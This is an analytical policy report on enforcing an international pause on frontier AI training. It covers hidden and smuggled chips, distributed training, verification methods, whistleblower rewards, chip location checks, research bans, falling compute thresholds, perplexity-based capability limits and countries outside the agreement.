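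**The estimate counts many owners as one.** If 100 people own 100 chips each and do not cooperate, each can perform 1.25 × 10^24 FLOP in a year. That is just over MIRI's cap but a fortieth of what a single owner could do with all 10,000 chips, even though the separate owners lose nothing to distribution. Some smuggled chips are probably spread out like this, because they reach their buyers through dozens of sellers. The single-owner figure suits a government with a secret programme. For everyone else, a drafter should estimate the largest group of chips that one owner controls and how easily somebody could buy the rest.

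Limits on data and memory would not matter much at first. A run of 1.25 × 10^26 FLOP would ideally train a model with a trillion parameters on about 20 trillion tokens, which is a little more text than DeepSeek-V3 used. A site with 100 H100s can hold only about 670 billion parameters, so its owner would have to train a smaller model on more text.

They matter a lot for the larger results. By the same rule of thumb, a run of 6 × 10^29 FLOP with the methods of the reference date would have needed 1,400 trillion tokens, nearly a hundred times as many as DeepSeek-V3 used. Nobody has trained on anything like that much text, so the number no longer corresponds to a known level of capability, and the assumed trend has been extended far beyond the evidence for it.

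**Discovery.** The formula gives what the chips could do if nobody found them. If inspectors have a 3 per cent chance of discovering the programme each month, the owner has a 31 per cent chance of being caught during the first one-year run and a 97 per cent chance within ten years. At 1 per cent a month, the chances are 11 and 70 per cent. A programme is therefore much less likely to survive ten years than to finish its first run. But finding one site with 100 chips removes only 1 per cent of the pool, unless it leads inspectors to the other sites.

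### Published estimates of the time available

Published estimates of how long a pause could last, or how soon someone could catch up, range from months to decades.

| Source | What the estimate measures | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Pause by the United States alone, until a Chinese company catches up | About 6 months |
| Scher and colleagues | Pause by the United States and China without worldwide enforcement, until the next developer catches up | A couple of years |
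| Gan | Time for a cheating country to catch up with a paused leader | 12 months at first, 5.7 after two years of pause |
| Gan | How long both countries would pay for enough monitoring | 19 months; 32 if monitoring costs half as much |
| Astral Codex Ten | Time for a country with 1.5 per cent of chips hidden to gain a decisive advantage | More than 10 years |
| A commenter on *AI 2040* | Delay from heavy limits on the supply of compute while algorithms keep improving | 15 to 30 years |

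The two estimates by Scher and colleagues concern countries that never joined, so hidden chips play no part in them. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two rivals that have both paused, with one of them six months behind. If the follower cheats, it progresses quickly at first by copying what the leader already knows. As the gap closes there is less to copy, and it has to rely on its own research. The catch-up time is

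ln(1 + δG/r) ÷ δ,

where G is the gap in capability, r is the speed of the follower's own research, and δ is the share of the gap that copying closes each month. This version of the formula holds r constant. In the full model compute doubles every six months even during the pause, so the follower's research speeds up and the catch-up time falls from 12 months to 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two.

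A shorter catch-up time leaves less time to detect cheating, so monitoring has to become more intensive and expensive. Under Gan's assumptions, monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to the two countries once the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months, which happens in month 19. If monitoring cost twice as much, the agreement would not be worthwhile even at the start. Gan calls the calibration illustrative and says there is no evidence to guide the assumptions about how much the countries value survival and control. At the start, a 32 per cent chance of catching a cheater in time is enough to deter cheating, but an attempt would still succeed 68 per cent of the time.

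Gan's deadline depends on compute continuing to grow. If a pause also stopped each country from adding chips, the follower's catch-up time in this model would stop shrinking. The model leaves out algorithmic progress made during a pause, which could shorten that time again.

The AI Futures Project's estimate of more than a decade, reported by Astral Codex Ten, applies to Plan A. Under that plan, declared projects keep building stronger AI until the mid-2030s, and the hidden project has to overtake them with a tiny share of the world's chips. This is why the estimate seems to conflict with the calculation above, in which 825,000 hidden chips at 40 per cent efficiency could perform a training run eight times as large as Grok 4's in the first year. Under a pause like MIRI's, the frontier does not advance, so a drafter cannot assume that hidden chips would take a decade to produce dangerous AI.

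AI Futures Project estimates that a covert programme in its scenario has a less than 10 per cent chance of both staying hidden and progressing fast enough to win, and concludes that a government would not find it worth trying. One reader objects that a government might cheat anyway, since an agreement that slows its rival is useful even if the covert programme fails.

The longest estimate, 15 to 30 years, comes from a commenter in the discussion of AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the scenario that sets out Plan A. The commenter expects scarce compute to slow algorithmic progress substantially, but gives no calculation. Another participant expects researchers who can publish freely to find an algorithm that makes AI superhuman on modest hardware. Limits on large data centres would then fail much sooner.

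## Keeping the pause enforceable as technology changes

In the ten-year estimate, the number of unregistered chips mattered most at first, and better algorithms later. A monitoring body would therefore start with hardware, but it would soon need rules on research and a way to lower its thresholds.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent methods for checking what countries do with AI chips. Three use equipment: security features inside the chips, taps on the cables between them, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues think that each method, fully developed, could verify compliance on its own, so a cheater would have to defeat all six. The methods that rely on people could start almost at once,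 but cheaters could probably get around the technical ones until researchers have solved a long list of problems.

They designed these layers for rules on thousands of chips running for months. MIRI's cap is much lower. At the speed its drafters assume, 100 H100s can reach it in 117 days, so the designers' confidence in the layers does not fully apply to it. Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* finds that countries could verify rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, but this finding may not fully apply to MIRI's cap either. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* sorts ten methods by the access they need. Some need little or no access from the suspected country, so they would still work if cooperation broke down.

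The table lists the main measures in the order a monitoring body could adopt them. The ratings are from Rahman. He rates a chip register with location checks as a single measure, and the table gives that rating to each of that measure's three parts. The times combine the draft's deadlines with rough judgement.

| Measure | What it counters | Time to take effect | Against companies and other private groups | Against states |
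|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locate existing chips and buy back broken ones | Used and unregistered chips | Days for the largest groups, two years for the smallest | High | Medium |
| Track new chips from the factory | Diverted chips and undeclared production | Weeks to months at known factories | High | Medium |
| Reward whistleblowers | Hidden sites, distributed training, banned research | Months | High | Low |
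| Inspect at short notice | Hidden sites and distributed training | Months | Medium | Medium |
| Build location checks into new chips | Diverted chips | One to five years | High | Medium |

### Finding and buying back existing chips

Owners will declare their chips more readily if they lose little by it. The draft by Scher and colleagues would let them keep ownership. A large data centre could stay where it is, with inspectors inside. The owner of a small number of chips might have to move them to a monitored facility and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Governments could offer cheap electricity in return, or buy the chips outright. The US Constitution requires fair compensation if the government seizes them.

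The government could buy up chips cheaply by the industry's standards. Rahman prices an 80-gigabyte A100 at $7,000, so enough A100s to match the combined speed of 10,000 H100s would cost about $220 million. Few evaders would sell their chips to the government, but a standing offer takes chips off the second-hand market before an evader can buy them. The offer should also cover broken chips, as the drafters suggest.

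Governments can start tracking chips before they sign an agreement. Scher and colleagues want authorities to know by then where every group of chips above 1,000 H100-equivalents is. In 2025 CNAS proposed that exporters notify the US government whenever a controlled chip is exported, re-exported or transferred to a new owner. Those notices would help authorities trace smuggled chips, because the records for those chips now tend to end with a middleman.

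A company that hides chips risks its business, and its suppliers have records of what it bought. But a state can order its own officials to leave chips off the register, so other countries have to check its declarations against sales records and intelligence.

### Following new chips from the factory

Production monitoring keeps new chips from adding to the unregistered stock. Under the draft, inspectors would follow each chip through manufacture, testing, packaging, assembly and installation in a declared facility. They would also track the high-bandwidth memory used in the chips. Any factory they cannot monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

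Inspectors can independently check the number of chips made by counting memory stacks. Each H100 uses five working stacks, so 50,000 stacks should end up in 10,000 H100s. If inspectors find only 9,000 finished chips, they need to see the other 5,000 stacks. They also have to count rejected chips, because the share of faulty chips varies and outsiders can't tell from records alone whether a chip was faulty or is missing.

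The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles is a good precedent for watching factory gates. It allowed American and Soviet inspectors to monitor former missile plants for thirteen years, weighing and sometimes X-raying vehicles as they left. Chips are much smaller than missiles, so inspectors would also have to work inside chip factories.

Most AI chips come from a few factories whose owners depend on foreign customers and suppliers, which gives inspectors a lot of leverage. China's own production is harder to cover. According to Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion article by a former congressman, Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. At the speeds that Rahman lists for Huawei's 910B and 910C chips, that would be 185,000 to 350,000 H100-equivalents. If one chip in a hundred went unregistered,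 that would add roughly 4,000 to 7,000 unregistered H100-equivalents a year, several times the diversion assumed in the earlier example.

The draft also lets the Executive Council limit how many AI chips the world makes each year. The limit is meant to allow worn-out chips to be replaced without building a stockpile that a country could use after leaving the agreement. Scher and colleagues consider a complete halt to production as a fallback if tracking fails. A halt would be simpler to check, but hospitals, companies and everyone else who runs existing models would gradually run short of chips.

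### Rewarding people who report violations

Whistleblowers are most useful against distributed training because such training takes more people. Suppose a run across many sites employs 500 people, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of reporting it in a given month. The chance that at least one of them reports it that month is 1 − 0.999^500, or 39 per cent. For a single data centre with 20 staff, the chance is 2 per cent.

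A state can choose loyal staff and threaten their families. If that cuts each person's monthly chance of blowing the whistle to one in 100,000, the monthly chance that anyone in the 500-person programme does so falls to 0.5 per cent. This is why Rahman rates whistleblowing high against private groups and low against states. The calculation assumes that people decide independently, but one arrest could silence all of them, or one public report could encourage others.

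The draft includes protections for people in such programmes. It would void any contract that forbids them to report, treat retaliation as a violation of the agreement, and require countries to offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. During the Cold War, an American law allowed up to 100 defectors a year to enter the country with their immediate families. The draft does not promise payment. Scher and colleagues think money would encourage reports but that governments might see it as paying their citizens to betray them.

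The United States may soon pay for information about smuggled chips. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* reports that the Senate passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which still needed House approval. People whose information leads to a fine would receive 10 to 30 per cent of it. The Commerce Department would have to set up a secure reporting site within 120 days and open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report.

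Both the payment and the deadline would need to change for a pause. Foreign governments rarely pay American fines, so someone who exposed a state programme might receive nothing under this scheme. The 60-day deadline is too long because 1,000 H100s can reach MIRI's cap in 12 days.

### Inspecting at short notice

An inspection can confirm a whistleblower's report. Under the draft, a country must admit inspectors within 24 hours once the Executive Council has approved a visit. In the meantime, officials may watch the site and check vehicles that leave. The draft allows at most 20 inspections of this kind a year in any one country. If one in ten suspected sites were real, 20 visits would have an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one, but the odds would be far worse without good intelligence.

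The approval step is the weak point because the council decides by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own sites. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the source of the idea, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's council votes to stop it. A drafter should copy that rule too, or at least deny a vote to the country under suspicion. Even then, countries may not ask for inspections. None requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

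Rahman cites the 18 inspections a year that the United States and Russia allowed each other under a nuclear arms treaty. Those inspectors arrived at short notice, but they went to declared bases, and it is harder to persuade a rival to open an undeclared building.

A successful inspection of one site in a distributed training network may expose the other sites through its equipment, records and staff. The training run may still continue, because the newest methods can tolerate losing some sites. Rahman therefore recommends inspecting suspected sites at the same time. Twenty inspections a year would cover at most a fifth of a network with a hundred sites.

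### Checking where a chip is

A location check measures how long a chip takes to answer. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the procedure. A server at a known place sends a signal, and the chip replies with proof of its identity. Nothing travels faster than light, so the chip cannot be further away than

distance = speed of light × delay ÷ 2.

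A reply after one millisecond means the chip is within 150 kilometres. Network and processing delays can only make the chip seem further away than it is. A quick reply can therefore confirm that a chip is in Singapore, but a slow one does not prove that it has left. The CAIS Action Fund, a campaign group that supports the idea, gives the accuracy as about 50 miles (80 kilometres). That is usually enough to tell which country a chip is in, but not whether it is in a declared data centre or a warehouse in the next town.

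The check also produces many false alarms. If chips failed as often as in Meta's training run and each fault caused a missed check, about 250 chips in a register of a million would miss a check each day without any cheating. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study from Georgetown University, concludes that delay-based checks are the best available method if inspectors follow up the leads. It also warns that the method has serious shortcomings that have received too little attention. It recommends that a single body know where every chip belongs, even after the chip changes hands several times, which would suit a pause well.

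Transformer reports an estimate that the necessary update to NVIDIA's firmware, the basic software on the chip, might cost less than a million dollars, but the update may not reach chips already in use. Rahman notes that many existing types lack the firmware it would depend on, and Scher and colleagues point out that owners can decline to install it. Nearly all of the 55 million H100-equivalents sold so far could therefore stay outside a compulsory system. For these chips, inspectors need the register and physical visits for as long as the hardware lasts.

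More ambitious designs would require a chip to renew a licence regularly, or let it communicate quickly only with approved neighbours. The limit on communication would directly hinder distributed training. Scher and colleagues expect that reliable versions would take two to five years to develop, and that making new chips or refitting old ones would then take more time. Even then, a state could study the chips in its own laboratories and try to disable the controls, though a small company would find that much harder.

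### The American chip-tracking bills

Congress is close to requiring location checks for exports. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that in early December 2026 the last senator whose consent was needed agreed to add three bills to the annual defence act. The bills are not yet law, but Congress has passed a defence act every year for more than half a century. The whistleblower bill is not among the three.

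The Chip Security Act would require exported advanced chips to have a way of showing whether someone has diverted them. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of chips as good as NVIDIA's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months. The Match Act would press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking machines to China. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported in November that the White House had worked with lawmakers on the bills without endorsing them. NVIDIA's industry group had called tracking untested and possibly infeasible, but the company now says it will require AI cloud companies outside the United States to use its tracking software.

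The Chip Security Act would do less to help a later pause than its name suggests. It covers chips sold or moved abroad, but 72 per cent of recent computing capacity went to the United States, the country about which the Chinese government would most want reassurance. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) examines the version that a House committee passed in March. That version gives the Commerce Department a year to require the first checks and potentially four years to require better ones. The department could choose periodic audits, which need not be unannounced, instead of location checks. It could also decide not to keep a record of each chip's location and user. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, argues that this record should be compulsory because inspectors could use it under a future treaty. Even a basic record would save them months of searching.

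The same bill could not require a kill switch, according to an earlier text quoted by the CAIS Action Fund. MIRI's draft, however, would let inspectors use remote deactivation.

### Restricting research

Chip controls cannot stop someone from finding a way to train the same model with a tenth of the computation. The draft therefore restricts four kinds of work:

- training methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train;
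- distributed training that would let developers work outside monitored facilities, and methods designed to get around the caps;
- better ways of manufacturing AI chips;
- faster or more efficient chip designs.

Each of these developments affects a factor in the margin formula. Better training methods raise the algorithmic gain, better distributed training raises distribution efficiency, used chips give an evader more chips, and new processors give it faster ones. More efficient chips also need less power, so a hidden site would be harder to find.

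A division of the Technical Body would classify restricted work as controlled or banned. Researchers could continue controlled work under monitoring. Countries would have to prevent anyone from doing, funding, teaching or publishing banned work. AI for particular uses, such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis, would stay legal unless it also advanced general abilities.

Scher and colleagues say they dislike this part of their proposal but consider it necessary for three reasons. Ordinary progress would eventually make home computers dangerous, and nobody should want inspectors monitoring them. A sudden advance like the transformer could use up years of the margin with little warning. And an approach other than today's neural networks might need so little computation that chip controls would be useless.

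A ban too weak to reach the break-even rate would still help. If it slowed the yearly gain from threefold to 1.5-fold, a training run at the cap would match Grok 4 about nine years later than it otherwise would.

### What nuclear secrecy achieved

The closest precedent is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about designing atomic weapons and producing their fuel secret from the moment anyone thought of it, even someone who had never worked for the government. Officials then decided what to release. A 1951 law also lets the government forbid inventors to publish or use a patentable invention that threatens national security. A pause could use similar powers, and its research division would do much the same job as the officials who classify nuclear information.

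Secrecy about nuclear weapons has a mixed record. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, with help from spies inside the American programme. In 1979 the US government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, then dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere. The Supreme Court never decided whether such secrecy is constitutional. Enriched uranium and plutonium remained hard to obtain, which probably did more to slow the spread of bombs than secrecy about the ideas. For AI, the corresponding barrier is access to chips, and better algorithms lower it by reducing the number of chips needed.

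Cryptography is a less encouraging example. Until 1996 the United States regulated exports of strong encryption as weapons exports, but researchers and companies abroad developed it anyway, and the government eventually relaxed the controls. The knowledge was already widespread, and the work required only an ordinary computer. AI research today lies between the two cases. Thousands of people know the main methods, but training a large model still takes hardware that most of them do not have.

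### Objections to a research ban

The first objection is that a ban on publishing or teaching mathematics would greatly restrict scientific freedom and speech. In 1996 an American court held that source code is speech too. Dangerous work is also hard to separate from harmless work, since a more efficient training method helps a cancer researcher as much as anyone else. Scher and colleagues reply that the restrictions should be narrow and that officials should answer researchers' questions about what they cover. They also mention the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists voluntarily agreed to avoid certain experiments with DNA. But those biologists helped write their own rules and expected to relax them as they learned more. A drafter could reproduce some of that by putting working scientists on the classification panel and making each ban expire unless the panel renews it.

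People also worry about surveillance. To check the ban, American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. A government could easily use the same powers against critics. Scher and colleagues answer that a race to superintelligence could concentrate far more power in the hands of a few people. Even if that is true, it doesn't protect researchers from abusive interviews. Baker and colleagues offer more practical safeguards for verification, such as limiting it to large-scale computing and requiring several parties to approve enforcement. The ban needs similar safeguards: a published list of restricted topics, a right to appeal, and a rule that officials may use interview records only to enforce the agreement.

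Whether inspectors could monitor AI researchers depends on how many people they would have to follow. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential to frontier work. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and tens of millions may know the basics. Inspectors could keep in touch with the companies' technical staff, much as a programme founded in 1994 helped former Soviet weapons scientists find peaceful work, but they could not follow tens of millions of people. Many past AI innovations also needed no more than eight H100 chips.

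A ban can still slow unmonitored research. Most researchers want a legal job, a salary and readers for their papers. If universities and companies stop funding a topic and journals stop publishing it, the people who continue have to work alone and cannot build on each other's results. Inspectors can also use the draft's list of approved training techniques as an indirect check, since an unfamiliar method in the code would suggest banned research.

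AI systems that do research are a newer problem. The draft assumed in 2025 that existing models could not contribute much to building better ones, but METR's 2026 findings at Anthropic make that assumption unsafe. A rule that covers only people would miss a company that uses thousands of AI agents to look for better training methods. The research ban should apply to whoever runs the agents, and inspectors at declared facilities would need to check what large groups of agents are working on. Companies already monitor their models for requests about biological weapons, but it is unclear how reliable such monitoring is. An agent improving a training method may also look much like one fixing ordinary software. Checking the agents' work could require closer inspection of inference than the draft was meant to require.

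### When and how to lower the thresholds

The thresholds will have to change however well the research ban works. The Director-General can make emergency changes to the FLOP caps, the registration limit and the boundaries of restricted research, but these lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves them. The council also holds a general review every three years, which is much too slow to be the main safeguard. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, the computation needed for a given capability falls 27-fold between reviews.

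The emergency power is fast, but it has the same weakness as the inspections. Either country can restore the old limit by refusing to agree. A country may have a good reason to refuse, for instance if its companies own many chips that the lower limit would cover. The parties can reduce this problem by agreeing in advance on what will trigger a change. The triggers below are suggestions, and negotiators would need to test the numbers.

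| Sign | Response |
|---|---|
| A model trained with 10^23 FLOP matches one that took 10^24 at signing | Lower the training cap tenfold |
| The computation needed for a fixed set of tests halves within six months | Review every threshold at once |
| A low-cost post-training method gives an old model a dangerous ability | Lower the post-training cap and monitor the chips that can run the model |
| A run across 100 small sites loses less than a fifth of its computation | Lower the registration limit |
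| Inspectors find a hidden group of more than 1,000 chips | Raise the estimate of unregistered chips and search again |
| A new type of processor trains a language model with 100 million parameters | Add it to the register and set a conversion to H100-equivalents |

The parties could also write a falling limit into the agreement and require both countries' consent to stop it. With an assumed gain of 1.5 times a year, the training cap would fall from 10^24 FLOP to about 4.4 × 10^23 after two years and 1.3 × 10^23 after five. If progress turned out to be slower, the countries could agree to delay the next cut, but without that agreement the stricter limit would take effect.

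### The supercomputer limits of the 1990s

The United States has already tried to keep a computing threshold up to date. In the 1990s, exporters needed a licence to sell computers above a certain speed to countries such as China, India and Russia. The government measured speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) and repeatedly raised the limit as ordinary processors improved.

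| Date of the decision or rule | Limit for civilian buyers (MTOPS) | Limit for military buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

In six years the limit rose 27-fold for civilian buyers and 95-fold for military ones. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates government programmes for Congress, examined the policy several times. Its *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000) concluded that controlling individual machines no longer kept powerful computing from countries of concern, because they could link smaller machines together. It also called MTOPS an outdated measure, which the government replaced in 2006.

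GAO still criticised the increase to 190,000 MTOPS in *More Thorough Analysis Needed to Justify Changes in High Performance Computer Controls* (2002). The government had not properly considered that the change would give these countries machines they had trouble building themselves, or that officials could not monitor how buyers used many of the exports. Clustering had weakened the controls without making them worthless, and distributed training does much the same to a limit on each site.

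A pause would be harder to enforce than those controls. When ordinary computers passed the export limit, officials could raise it and stop trying to control those machines, and manufacturers welcomed each increase. Under a pause, the limit has to come down because better algorithms make the same chips more dangerous. Over six years, it would need to fall 11-fold if algorithms improved 1.5-fold a year, and 729-fold if they improved threefold a year. Each cut would forbid work that had been legal and bring more laboratories onto the register, giving their owners strong reason to lobby against it.

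Governments have tightened a treaty quickly before. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 first required countries to halve their use of the main chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Within five years, the parties had brought forward a complete phase-out in rich countries to 1996. A two-thirds majority can speed up the schedule for everyone, so no single country has a veto. That voting rule is a good model for an AI pause, but a pause may meet more resistance, because companies had substitutes for the chemicals to sell and there is no obvious substitute for a more capable AI model.

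### Limiting capability instead

A limit on what models can do would not need constant revision, because a better algorithm would only make a developer reach it sooner. At the end of November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed something like this. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they want companies to agree on a series of limits and to pass each one only after showing that their safeguards are good enough. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the measure.

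Perplexity is calculated from the probability p that a model gives to each word or part of a word that actually comes next:

perplexity = e^(average of −ln p).

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and better models have lower perplexity. Developers already track perplexity throughout training, so inspectors could stop a run when it fell to a set limit. Most tests of ability, by contrast, work well only on a finished model.

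Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, responded a few days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published his company's results and offered to work on the idea. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that developers could easily manipulate it, and that using it would encourage them to do more reinforcement learning. The evidence on reasoning models supports him, since reinforcement learning can make models much more capable without making them better at predicting ordinary text.

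A perplexity limit is particularly vulnerable to manipulation because developers would want their models to look worse. They could train a model to predict the test text badly without making it worse at writing software. Inspectors would have to keep the text secret, change it often and allow for the different ways models divide text into tokens. They would also need access to the model, so they could not enforce the limit on a training run they had not found.

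A drafter should therefore keep the compute cap, which inspectors can connect to physical chips, and use capability as a second reason to stop a declared run. Perplexity could be one measure of capability during pre-training, and practical tests of programming, scientific work and AI research could follow. Those tests could also trigger the cap reductions described above.

### Countries outside the agreement

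About 18 per cent of the computing capacity sold since 2022 went to countries other than the United States and China. For a stock of 55 million H100-equivalents, that share would be almost 10 million. American companies own many of these chips and could be required to register them wherever they are. But if 1 per cent of the 10 million belonged to countries that stayed out of the pause, those countries could pool about 100,000 H100-equivalents and reach MIRI's cap in three hours.

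The draft relies first on restricting supply. Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking machines to countries that have not joined. Those countries could still rent computing from monitored data centres, but members could withdraw that access too. This gives a country with few chips a reason to join, since only members could normally buy more. The restrictions work more slowly on a country with a large stock, because its old chips may keep working for a decade.

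Refusing to sell can also encourage others to build what they cannot buy. The former congressman in Townhall recalls voting in 1998 to treat American communications satellites as weapons for export purposes. Foreign manufacturers responded by developing satellites without American parts and advertising them as free of American controls. He fears that the new chip bills will push China's chipmakers to do the same. The comparison is fair for controls aimed at China, and a separate supply chain would make a pause harder to enforce because inspectors would know less about it. If China were a member, however, the agreement would cover its factories, and few other countries could build advanced chips without help from members. Satellites were also much easier to make without American parts than advanced chips are to make without ASML's machines.

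An AI pause could face holdouts, as the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty and built nuclear weapons. North Korea joined, left and then tested a weapon despite the threat of sanctions. The treaty survived these failures, but Scher and colleagues think that a single superintelligence anywhere would be a disaster for everyone. Their proposal would therefore require a country that wants to leave to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large groups of chips first. They also suggest that the United States and China could install switches that let each permanently disable the other's chips. Neither government would readily accept this, since its rival could use the switch in an unrelated crisis.

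If sanctions fail, the draft allows members to sabotage or attack an AI project, even in a country that never joined. This threat is most credible against one large data centre. A training run spread over a hundred ordinary buildings would be much harder to attack without hurting people nearby, and it could continue after losing several buildings. A mistaken strike could also start a war over chips that were doing something harmless. Because distributed training makes the threat steadily less useful, members would do better to persuade the remaining chip-owning countries to join before the pause begins, by offering them access to monitored computing and a say in the council's decisions.
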